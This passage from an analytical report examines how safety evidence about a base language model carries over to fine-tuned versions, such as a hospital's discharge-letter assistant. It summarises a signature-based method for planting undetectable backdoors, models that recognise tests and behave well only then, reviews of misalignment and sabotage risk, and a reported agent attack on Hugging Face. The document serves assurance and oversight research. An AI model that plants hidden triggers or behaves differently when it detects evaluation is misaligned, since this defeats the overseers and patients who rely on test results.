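Engineers can arrange such a handover more exactly with an assume–guarantee contract. The supplier of a component states a guarantee and the assumptions it depends on, and the user of the component has to show that those assumptions hold. An assessor of the base might offer the letter assistant's developer the following contract (the figures are invented).

| Guarantee about the base | Assumptions | What the assistant's developer must show |
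|---|---|---|
| The model obeys fewer than 1 in 1,000 instructions hidden in patients' notes | These exact weights; typed English notes of up to 20 pages; hidden instructions of the kinds in the test | The weights are the same; longer notes never reach the model; the notes contain no other route for instructions, such as scanned images |
| The model copies 99.9 per cent of drug names and doses correctly | These exact weights; the drug names and abbreviations in the test | The weights are the same; the hospital's doctors use the same names and abbreviations |
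| The training data for the base contained none of this hospital's records | The base developer's records are complete | Which patients' letters, if any, the hospital added in fine-tuning |

The guarantee about training data still holds after the hospital fine-tunes the model, because it concerns how the developer made the base. The other two guarantees concern the model's behaviour, which fine-tuning can change.

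*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes contracts of this type for systems that contain language models. Since the output of such a model varies, each contract holds only with some probability, which is the share of runs meeting the assumption that also meet the guarantee. Suppose that a fraction a of the hospital's letters breaks an assumption, and that the guarantee fails for a fraction g of the remaining letters. The assessor can then promise only that it fails for no more than

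a + (1 − a)g

of all letters. If 2 per cent of patients have notes that are too long, and g is 0.001, the limit is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1 per cent. Nearly all of that comes from letters outside the contract, and a perfect base would bring the limit down only to 2 per cent. The hospital could do much better with a short program that counts pages and leaves the overlong cases for a doctor to write up. For the letters that the assistant still drafted, a would be zero and the limit 0.1 per cent.

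A page counter cannot help with the assumption about the weights. If the hospital fine-tunes the base, that assumption fails for every letter, so a is 1 and the contract guarantees nothing about behaviour. The assessor would have to offer a wider contract, for example one stating that no version made by low-rank adaptation on up to 5,000 discharge letters obeys more than 1 in 500 hidden instructions. Tests of the base alone could not support this. The assessor would need to make a range of trial versions, test them all, and argue that the hospital's version resembles them. This would make the base assessment more expensive, but every developer who kept within the stated limits could use the result.

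Written contracts also make changes easier to handle. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), on enforceable commitments for AI agents, uses an assurance case to record which conditions each contract depends on. If a payment provider changes its access policy, an assessor can trace that condition to the contracts whose proofs use it. With a similar record for a base model, an assessor who found that a guarantee was wrong could find every version that relied on it and leave the others alone.

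### Components assessed without a known use

The car industry has a comparable arrangement. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, allows a supplier to develop and analyse a component, called a "safety element out of context", without knowing which vehicle it will go into. The supplier assumes conditions of use, and the carmaker has to check them against the real design.

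McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult in practice. One of them advised on an electric vehicle with a flat "pancake" motor. A carmaker could arrange such motors in at least four ways: one at each wheel; one on the rear axle and one at each front wheel; one on the rear axle only; or one at each rear wheel only. The same fault has different effects in these designs. If the only motor cuts out, the car loses all its power, but if one of two rear-wheel motors cuts out, the other may pull the car to one side. With ten ways for a motor to fail, a supplier would have at least 40 combinations to analyse, while a carmaker who had settled on one design might have about ten. McDermid and colleagues conclude that dealing with this variety is more complex than analysing an actual design.

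More complex work by the supplier can still save effort overall. If 20 carmakers would otherwise analyse ten failures each, the supplier replaces 200 analyses with 40, which saves effort as long as the carmakers can check the assumptions quickly. The supplier could also approve the motor for the rear axle only, which would make the analysis easier but leave fewer customers to share its cost. Someone assessing a base model faces the same choice, because a narrow guarantee takes less work to support but covers fewer versions.

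The comparison with a motor makes base models look easier to assure than they are, because a supplier can write down what a motor should do for every input. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) argued that this does not hold for components made by machine learning, because their training data sets are inherently incomplete. It recommended that ISO 26262 set separate safety requirements for functions that nobody can fully specify. That analysis concerned components with a single job in a car, whereas a general-purpose model has no fixed list of jobs.

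### The argument that a base assessment can never be complete

*Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (Mock, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024), a white paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, takes this difficulty further. It argues that assessors can establish the trustworthiness of a specific application, but never of a base model in general.

Their main reason is that the assessment would always be incomplete. Nobody can prove mathematically that an AI application deserves trust, so assessors have to argue that their evidence is sufficient. What evidence is sufficient depends on what the application is supposed to do and which inputs it will receive. A base model has an open-ended set of tasks in an unlimited number of fields, so no set of results can be sufficient for the model as a whole. Mock and colleagues write that it is "impossible to verify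 that a foundation model 'can do everything'".

More testing does not remove the problem, because an assessor who has tested a model on 1,000 tasks can predict its performance on another only if the new task resembles the old ones. Mock and colleagues warn that a model that summarises general texts well may not do so with legal texts or tenders, where even a human reader would need specialist knowledge to recognise what is important. A patient's notes also require specialist knowledge, so the same warning applies to them.

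They add two reasons that concern values and risks. Improving one quality of a model may make another worse. A highly accurate system may, for example, reproduce unfair patterns in real data. Only the purpose of an application can settle how much weight each quality deserves. The purpose also determines how much an error matters. If software that recognises people in camera images fails to notice someone, the error is a nuisance when the software controls a porch light, but it could kill someone when the software helps to run a driverless train.

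This argument is convincing against certifying a base model as trustworthy without qualification, but much weaker against a claim such as "the model follows fewer than 1 in 1,000 instructions hidden in this kind of document". An assessor can support that claim without testing any other task, and can count the failures without deciding how serious they are. The developer of each version can then judge whether the rate is low enough for its purpose. Mock and colleagues recommend using benchmarks, including fairness benchmarks, to choose a suitable base. They object only to treating the results as proof that the finished application can be trusted.

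They also cite research reporting that biased data used for adaptation can make an application discriminate, even when the bias enters only at that stage. A version may therefore treat two groups unequally even if the base was correctly found to treat them equally, and narrower claims do not avoid this problem.

### Narrower claims and reusable modules

Habli and colleagues agree that safety depends on context, but they want assessors to examine some behaviours of the base in advance. Their examples are hiding behaviour during tests and undermining human oversight, which are worrying whatever the model is for. Developers should establish with high confidence that a model does not behave in these ways, and assess the risk to safety as soon as they know where people will use it. One team could search a base for such behaviour on behalf of all its users, so that they don't each have to repeat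 the work.

These claims would be of limited help to a hospital. The upstream frameworks that McDermid and colleagues reviewed concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, whereas the letter assistant's developer needs to know whether the model drops the "no" from "no known allergies". A health service could fill the gap by commissioning an intermediate module, in which assessors test one base on clinical text for all the hospitals that use it. The module's claims would be more relevant to each hospital than those of a general assessment, and many hospitals could still use them.

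Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, provide some support for working with limited claims. They reviewed 112 studies and found that AI safety cases most often make conditional claims and back them with tests or other observations. One of their own examples is the claim that a system is safe when authorised employees use it with text from internal sources. They propose that developers build cases from modules that they can reuse across systems and contexts. Developers would reuse the structure of the argument but supply a new claim and new evidence each time, so they would save some of the effort of designing a case but none of the testing.

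Lee and colleagues come closer to reusing evidence in their pattern for systems that keep changing. After an update, the developer shows that staff followed the procedure for approving changes, that the new version is not significantly worse than the old one on safety benchmarks, and that continuous monitoring results stay within preset limits. A hospital could treat fine-tuning as an update and the base as the old version. It would need to be careful in applying the "not significantly worse" criterion, because a short test can miss a small decline.

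In Lee and colleagues' worked example, a government pilot replaced one of two human reviewers of tenders with GPT-4o, which received the documents and scoring rules in its prompt and had no extra training. They assessed the whole arrangement from the beginning and used no evidence from an earlier assessment of GPT-4o, so the example does not test reuse. On 200 synthetic tenders, the inconsistency between the model and a human reviewer averaged 2.8 per cent, against 3.0 per cent between two humans, and the agreed limit was 5 per cent. These figures measure agreement, and two reviewers can agree on a bad score. Lee and colleagues also warn that a supplier may update such a model without notice, so any contract about it would have to name the exact release.

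In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise a proposal for a separate "pretraining safety case", because decisions at one stage of development affect the others and a safety case should allow people to judge the system as a whole. They compare AI models with aircraft engines, which are safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout development. Tests before release are only one of many steps in that process.

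Habli also helped write the BIG argument, so this is hardly an objection to all modules. But it does identify a danger in the letter assistant. Suppose the base assessor finds that the model writes "unclear from the notes" when information is missing, and the hospital trains its doctors to check those passages with particular care. Fine-tuning the model on doctors' old letters, which are more confident, could teach it to omit the warning. Patients would then be at risk even though the base assessor's tests and the doctors' training were both sound. One person or team therefore has to be responsible for the complete case and look for ways that one module affects another.

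### A precedent for reuse: smart cards

Security certifiers already reuse evidence about one part of a product when they assess the whole, a practice they call composition. According to the European Cyber Security Organisation, ECSO (2022), the aim is to reuse as much as possible of the evidence and results that come with a certified component. Its members expect to need composition for cloud systems, factories and cars, which have become too complex to certify any other way.

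The method comes from smart cards, such as bank cards. Laboratories test their security under Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating IT products. SOG-IS's *Composite product evaluation and certification* (2024), from a group of European certification authorities, explains that composite evaluation began as an efficient way to assess these cards and similar devices. Each card has a platform, which includes the chip, and an application. Many applications can run on the same platform, much as many specialised versions can be built on the same base model.

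One laboratory evaluates the platform and writes an evaluation technical report (ETR) for composite evaluation. The laboratory that evaluates an application can use this report instead of repeating the whole examination of the platform. The form in SOG-IS's *ETR for composite evaluation* (2024) begins with the product's name, developer, certification body and certificate reference, so the second laboratory knows which platform the results describe. The combined product still needs some evaluation of its own. SOG-IS's *Composite product evaluation for Smart Cards and similar devices* (2018) lists the extra tasks for evaluators and sets out what the parties must deliver to one another.

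Certifiers also limit how far they can rely on an old platform certificate, because a chip that resisted every known attack when a laboratory tested it may not resist attacks invented later. Common Criteria (2012) updated its rules on the validity of platform certificates for composition. Under SOG-IS's *ETR for composite evaluation* (2015), a laboratory that uses the report and finds a failure or vulnerability in the platform, including one that results from better attack methods, must inform the body that certified the platform.

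The method is still current. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes *Composite product evaluation for smart cards and similar devices for CC3.1* (2024) as one of the state-of-the-art documents for its certification scheme, and last updated the page in December 2025.

Assessors of base models could copy much of this procedure. A base report could identify the exact release, state when its findings need review, and require anyone who discovers a fault in the base to tell its assessor. If one hospital found that the base followed instructions hidden in a certain type of document, the assessor could then warn all the others.

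### A failure of reuse: Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket left its flight path at an altitude of about 3,700 metres, broke up and exploded. This happened about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, according to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996). The European Space Agency's summary of the inquiry, *Ariane 501* (1996), reports that the rocket behaved normally for 36 seconds, and then both of its inertial reference systems, which supplied the data for guidance, failed at the same time.

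Engineers had reused guidance software from the earlier Ariane 4. According to BTW Media's account of the Board's findings, the new rocket's trajectory produced a value too large for the format in which the software tried to store it. The conversion, part of an alignment function inherited from the older rocket, had no protection against this. The processors shut down, invalid data reached the flight controls, and the resulting nozzle commands turned the rocket until aerodynamic forces broke it up.

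The Board blamed errors in the software's specification and design. It also found that the reviews and tests for Ariane 5 had not included adequate analysis of the inertial reference system or of the complete flight control system (quoted in This Day in Aviation's *4 June 1996, 12:34:38 UTC, T + 00:00:39*). Either analysis could have revealed the problem before the launch.

In contract terms, the software relied on the assumption that a certain value would stay within range. The assumption was true of Ariane 4, but the engineers did not adequately check it for Ariane 5. No number of Ariane 4 flights could provide evidence about values that the rocket never produced. The second inertial system did not help, because the same cause disabled both.

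A hospital could repeat this mistake without changing any of the model's weights. Suppose an assessor tested the base on short medical notes, and the hospital then gave it the records of patients with 40 previous admissions. The test results would still be true, but they would provide very little evidence about those patients' letters. Testing the complete assistant on such records would be the equivalent of the tests that the Ariane 5 programme lacked.

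### How a fine-tuned model differs from both

In both cases, people reused a component without changing it. Adding an application to a smart card does not alter the chip that the laboratory examined. The Ariane software was also unchanged, and the trouble came from its new surroundings. Fine-tuning, however, changes both the component that the assessor examined and how it is used.

| What someone reuses | Is it still the part that people assessed? | Do the original conditions still hold? |
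|---|---|---|
| Certified smart-card platform | Yes | The second laboratory checks |
| Ariane 4 software in Ariane 5 | Yes | No, and the tests did not reveal it |
| Base model with new prompts or retrieval | Yes, if the supplier has not updated it | The developer has to check |
| Fine-tuned base model | No | The developer has to check |

The smart-card method therefore suits versions that rely on prompts or retrieval. Their developers can confirm that they have the right base by calculating a digital fingerprint of the weights file, because the fingerprint changes if even one weight changes. Calculating it requires access to the file, which some suppliers withhold.

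A fully fine-tuned model will never match the fingerprint of its base, but a fingerprint check can miss low-rank adaptation. The base file would pass the check, but the assistant would be running on the base plus its add-on, a combination that the base assessor has never tested. A certificate for such a version would have to identify both files.

The hospital also cannot judge the effect of a change from its size. A smart-card laboratory can identify the boundary between the application and the platform and concentrate its extra work there. Fine-tuning on discharge letters has no such boundary, since the weights the model uses to write a letter may also help it recognise a hidden instruction or report that information is missing. The hospital therefore cannot retest only the part it meant to change. Before relying on any of the base's behavioural results, it needs evidence of how this kind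 of fine-tuning affects them, either from experiments on similar versions or from its own tests.

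## What can be shown about a base model that cannot be inspected

A hospital can ask whether a finding about the base model still holds after fine-tuning only once someone has established that finding. How much an assessor can establish depends on what the developer lets them see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) examines this technique by technique and concludes that a rigorous audit requires more than studying outputs. It also concludes that readers need to know what access the auditors had before they can interpret an audit.

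### What each kind of access can support

Casper and colleagues distinguish three kinds of access to a model. Black-box access allows only queries. White-box access lets an assessor see the weights and the activity inside the network as it runs, and fine-tune the model. "Outside-the-box" access covers how the developer made and uses the model, including training data, documentation, internal test results and help from staff. The table applies these kinds of access to the discharge-letter assistant, with separate rows for records and staff.

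| Access | Claims about the base that it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | The model obeys fewer than 1 in 1,000 hidden instructions of the kinds in the test | Very rare faults, faults with an unusual trigger, and whether the supplier has since changed the model |
| Weights | The model resists attacks designed with knowledge of its weights; the hospital has the same file that the assessor tested | What the model learned from |
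| Training data and records | The data contained none of this hospital's letters and none of the test questions | How the finished model behaves |
| Staff and internal documents | The developer followed up the failures that its own tests found | Anything the staff have missed or will not discuss |

A hospital that downloads an open model has the weights but often no training records. An assessor working inside a company may have plenty of documents but permission to use only a few models.

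Access to the weights allows much stronger attacks. An assessor who has them can calculate which small change to an input would move the model towards a wrong answer, make it, and repeat. Someone with only queries has to search more or less by trial and error. The calculation is harder for text than for images, because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount, and Casper and colleagues accept that people writing prompts by hand are still among the most effective attackers of language models. But attacks that use the weights find different faults, because they often produce text that looks like gibberish, which a human tester would be very unlikely to try. Some strings that researchers developed on open models also worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights they did not have.

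It is also hard to tell from queries which part of a system produced a result. Suppose a base model appears to refuse every dangerous request, but a filter on the supplier's service is blocking them. A company that built on the model without the filter would lose that protection, even though the test result was correct. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and received both the final model and a "railfree" version, apparently without the usual safeguards. Comparing the two could show an assessor how much of the good behaviour comes from the model itself.

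Fine-tuning access is the most useful kind for shared assessment, because the assessor can make trial versions and test them. Casper and colleagues also recommend it, because a little further training can bring out harmful knowledge that a model still has but was trained not to reveal.

Developers worry that outsiders with this much access could leak a model or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting assessors run their tools on the developer's servers without copying the weights, or work in a secure room on the developer's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects nuclear sites in person, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Financial auditors also see confidential records, under contracts and laws that punish disclosure.

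### A trigger that no practical number of queries can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, proves that a dishonest developer can add a hidden trigger to any classifier so that no feasible number of queries would reveal it. Classifiers are models that sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or refuse.

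The method uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check with a matching public key. The developer builds this check into the model. For each loan application, the model tests whether some minor details, such as the last digits of certain figures, form a valid signature for the rest of the application. If they do, the model gives the answer the developer wants, and otherwise it gives its normal answer. Anyone with the secret key can therefore get an application approved by changing a few digits.

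An assessor without the key would have to forge a valid signature to find an application on which the altered model and the original disagree. If forgery is infeasible, then finding the trigger is too. Suppose a random guess has one chance in 2¹²⁸ of being a valid signature. An assessor who made a billion guesses a second for a billion years would have less than one chance in ten trillion of finding one.

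The proof assumes that secure signature schemes exist, which is unproven but widely accepted in cryptography, and that the assessor has realistic computing power. The general result also assumes that the assessor can only query the model, since someone with the weights might notice the part that checks signatures. For a few simpler training methods, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the trigger stays hidden even from someone with the weights and all the training data, because the developer tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Developers do not train large language models by those methods, so this stronger result does not apply to them directly, but it shows that full access does not guarantee finding a planted fault.

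Ordinary faults are still easy to find. If a letter assistant dropped an allergy from one letter in 200, a random sample of 3,000 letters would contain about 15 such omissions, and the chance of seeing none would be less than one in a million. The hospital's measured error rate would also still be correct for normal use, because a trigger that an assessor could not find in a billion years would not turn up by accident in a patient's notes. Queries can therefore support the claim that the assistant rarely makes harmful errors, but not the claim that nobody can control it. For that, the hospital has to rely on who made the base and how they protected the files. Fine-tuning may not remove a trigger, as experiments with planted faults have found.

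### When a model recognises a test

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to tests by query. It argues that every audit should include them because they provide concrete evidence about the particular system and their results are guaranteed to match how it would behave in practice. The second reason holds only if the model behaves the same way whether or not the input looks like a test.

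Recent models often show signs of recognising a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Forkast reported that tests by the evaluator Apollo Research found such signs in 41.1 per cent of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also covers "verbalized metagaming", in which the model's written reasoning discusses how its answer will be graded or rewarded. A few days after publishing the card, OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

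Suppose, as a simple case, that a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 41.1 per cent of tests. Of 3,000 tests without a failure, only about 1,767 then provide evidence about real use. The assessor can say that the failure rate is below about 1 in 589, instead of 1 in 1,000, and would need about 5,100 tests without a failure to support the 1 in 1,000 figure. If the model recognised every test, no number of tests would be enough.

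This calculation could be too pessimistic, since a model that recognises a test may still behave as it would otherwise, or too optimistic, since a model may recognise a test without showing it in its reasoning. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as one limitation of its argument that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. The same problem was the main point of disagreement in METR's (2026) March review of an earlier Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6.

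The problem is most serious for claims about deception or sabotage, because the assessor fears that the model will behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. It is probably less serious for missing allergies. The hospital also has an advantage over the assessor of the base, because it can sample letters that the assistant drafted in normal service. Nothing in those letters would identify them as a test, provided that nobody marks them for review until the assistant has written them.

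### From reading reports to working inside the company

When Casper and colleagues wrote, outside assessors of the leading closed models had relied mainly on queries, as far as the public knew. Access has since improved a good deal. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the full draft of its report and other internal material, answered written questions and let METR interview staff. In early 2026, four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited written reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* used this access to assess the companies rather than particular models. A company-level assessment suits a regulator better than a hospital, which needs findings about the release it intends to use.

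Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that even good access to a finished model comes too late. A model can do harm inside the company long before its release, for example by corrupting the training of its successor, and the risk depends partly on how well staff monitor it. Its main example is an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so tests of the finished model could not have caught it.

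### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In October 2026, three METR researchers published a review of Anthropic's argument that misalignment in its models was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. (A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend.) For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal version of the report. They could check whether the argument supported its conclusion and whether the public version fairly represented the evidence, but they could not repeat the tests or question the staff who ran them. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

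Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that the misalignment it knew about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment it did not know about was very unlikely. It based the last claim partly on experience with its earlier models, so even the developer of a base model depends on evidence from one model applying to another.

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report far from adequate to rule out misalignment confidently, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if one arose. They also thought, based on examples withheld from the public version, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

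Their reason for agreeing matters to anyone who builds on such a model. Fine-tuning a model on discharge letters is unlikely to give it the skills to sabotage a company, so a claim that rests on missing abilities may well hold for the hospital's version. Fine-tuning can undo some alignment training, so a claim that rests on that training is more fragile. But the claim about missing abilities will expire when a more capable base replaces this one, and it could fail earlier if someone gives the model powerful new tools.

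METR had far more access for two reports it published on 5 November. According to a Japanese news report by Kanehiro Akinai (2026), Anthropic had announced on 15 October that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team, with company computers and desks. Anthropic could not veto the publication of METR's risk analysis.

With this access, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) could examine extensive internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models Anthropic had on 15 July, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

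Readers outside Anthropic cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to describe what was missing. It warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

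A developer who builds on an Anthropic model can therefore cite METR's opinion in an assurance case but not the evidence behind it. Base-model developers could instead give their customers' assessors a confidential technical report, like the one smart-card laboratories share.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI announced its own arrangements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines OpenAI's description, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), with the assessors' accounts.

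| Assessor | What it will examine | What it may use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would detect this | Selected models from different stages of training, training data, monitoring records and some staff |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its own tools for analysing the internals of a model |
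| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Models from different stages of that run, with records of their behaviour |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating for reward | A few models, selected tests, records of past tests and documents from safety cases |

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from the organisation will spend four months inside OpenAI and may explain publicly how the conditions limited their work. They can publish what an OpenAI employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, they may say so.

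Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a shorter, six-week project starting in early December. OpenAI pays only for computing and facilities, but it approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for more access. It can also ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce may not publish results on models that only OpenAI's staff use, though a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. This rule hides some of the most worrying evidence from the public, but it also means that everything Transluce publishes will concern models that other companies can build on.

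The access is narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Transluce says its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Von Arx argued that conversations with staff matter because they show assessors what they have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

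More access would not answer every question. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and that a good benchmark score may only mean that training taught the model to do well on the benchmark. Companies rarely make structured claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. Assume–guarantee contracts would give outsiders more specific claims to check.

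If the embedded assessors' work goes well, the hospital could use it to support one part of its case, the claim that the base does not hide its behaviour from its testers. That would make the hospital's other test results more believable. The assessors will not study drug doses or missing allergies.

### Using a base that nobody fully understands

A hospital can measure the error rate in discharge letters without knowing how the base model works. A large random sample of real letters is better evidence of that rate than any inspection of the weights that researchers can currently carry out. Doctors likewise prescribe some drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, because trials have measured what the drugs do. Google made a similar argument in 2021, when it told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code,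 such as studying its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated, and their case is stronger than Google's for deliberate tampering and rare failures.

Outcome testing can justify each use of an opaque base model, but every version needs its own sample, so sharing a base does not reduce the testing needed.

The simple checks that Bloomfield and Rushby favour offer better savings. Suppose the model writes a wrong dose in 1 per cent of letters, and a short program compares every dose with the prescribing record. Engineers can examine such a program line by line. If they are 99 per cent confident that it has no faults, and if a faulty program would catch nothing at all, the chance that a letter reaches the doctor with a wrong dose is

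0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000. This assumes that the prescribing record is right and that a fault in the program is no more likely when the model is wrong. To show such a low rate by testing letters alone, the hospital would have to check about 30,000 of them without finding a wrong dose. To show that the model's own rate is below 1 per cent, it needs only about 300.

The program also remains valid when the hospital fine-tunes the model again or switches to another base. Other hospitals with the same kind of prescribing record could use it too, which makes it easier to share than most findings about the base.

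The program cannot detect omissions from the free text, so a hospital might use a second language model to look for them. It would then have to assure that model as well, and if both models came from the same base, they might miss the same things. Checks that are too strict also take up doctors' time. If the dose program wrongly stopped one letter in 20, doctors would have to sort out 50 correct letters in every 1,000.

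Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal activity, could eventually make the base model less opaque. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. An assessor who can only query the model has to collect examples and look for a pattern, but one with access to the weights can train a small program to predict a user's politics from the model's internal activity. If that activity contains no information about the user's politics, the model cannot be using it to adapt its answers.

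That would be strong evidence, but it is hard to obtain. The small program may fail because it is too crude to find information that the model does use. If it succeeds, the assessor learns only that the information is present, and still has to find out whether it affects the answers. When Casper and colleagues wrote, researchers had thoroughly explained only networks that did simple tasks, and had not worked out how to do the same for large models. Nothing in the 2026 assessments gives an assessor 95 per cent confidence that the design is free of faults, the level that would reduce testing tenfold.

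For now, these tools are more useful for answering narrow questions, and who can use them depends on who holds the weights. A hospital with an open model can have its own fine-tuned version examined instead of assuming that an explanation of the base still applies. With a closed model, it has to rely on people like Goodfire's researchers, whose findings are mainly for OpenAI's own staff.

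## Experiments on whether fine-tuning preserves tested behaviour

Researchers can find out whether a base model's test results survive fine-tuning by testing the base, fine-tuning it and repeating the test. Most have measured refusal, meaning whether a model declines requests for help with things like building a bomb or writing a death threat. A discharge-letter assistant will rarely receive such requests, but refusal is a reasonable behaviour to check for damage because developers train models to refuse and test the result heavily.

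In 2023, Qi and colleagues gave the first well-known demonstration that fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less safe, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of ordinary questions and answers, and both models then gave more harmful responses on average. Other researchers soon found the same effect after training on school arithmetic. Later studies have tried to measure the effect and find out whether it is predictable.

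### The same recipe can give different results

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B (about 1 billion weights) and Mistral-7B (about 7 billion). They trained each model with LoRA on 14,624 question-and-answer pairs from either Alpaca or Dolly, none with safety-related questions. They ran each combination of model and dataset with five random seeds, which determine chance details of training. Each run made five passes (epochs) through the data, and they saved a copy of the model (a checkpoint) after each pass. This produced 100 checkpoints, and a further experiment added 50.

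The checkpoints were tested on the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench. A second language model judged whether each answer gave substantial help. The harmfulness score is the share of requests that received such help. Fine-tuning raised the score substantially for both models and both datasets.

The size of the rise depended partly on chance. After four epochs on Dolly, Llama scored from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests between models made from the same data with the same settings. Even a single checkpoint gave different scores when Fraser and colleagues tested it five times. When asked to insult Asian students, one model scolded the user on one attempt and wrote xenophobic abuse on another. A hospital that retrains its assistant on the same letters therefore has a new version to test, even if it keeps the same settings.

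In the further experiment, Fraser and colleagues had Llama answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions itself and then trained it on its own answers, which did far less damage. After one epoch on its own Dolly answers the model was slightly safer than before, and after more epochs it was slightly less safe. Fraser and colleagues conclude that the damage comes mainly from new content or formatting in the training data, not from the fine-tuning process itself. A hospital might therefore do less damage to the base's safety by having it draft letters, asking doctors to correct them and training on the corrected drafts, which would be closer to the base's own writing than old letters are. The experiment did not test this.

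### How far refusal falls

Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, present SafeTune, a software library for measuring and repairing the damage fine-tuning does to a model's safety. They fine-tuned four open models on up to five kinds of harmless data, using one epoch of LoRA each time, and averaged the refusal rates across seven benchmarks. The table gives each model's refusal rate before fine-tuning and the change afterwards, in percentage points.

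| Model | Before | Maths | Code | General instructions (Dolly) | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | Not tested | Not tested |

Fifteen of the 16 versions refused less than the models they came from. Each result comes from a single run, so the five changes of less than six points could be chance, given the spread that Fraser and colleagues found. The other 11 changes, all falls of 15.7 points or more, are probably too large for that. The subject of the training data is not enough to predict the result, since training on code had almost no effect on Qwen but removed most of the smaller Llama's refusals.

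A small check would catch most of these failures. If a base model refuses 80.3 per cent of requests and its medical version refuses 56.5 per cent, an assessor who tests about 40 randomly chosen requests has a 95 per cent chance of detecting the fall, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. Detecting the 2.8-point fall after maths training would take about 2,300 requests.

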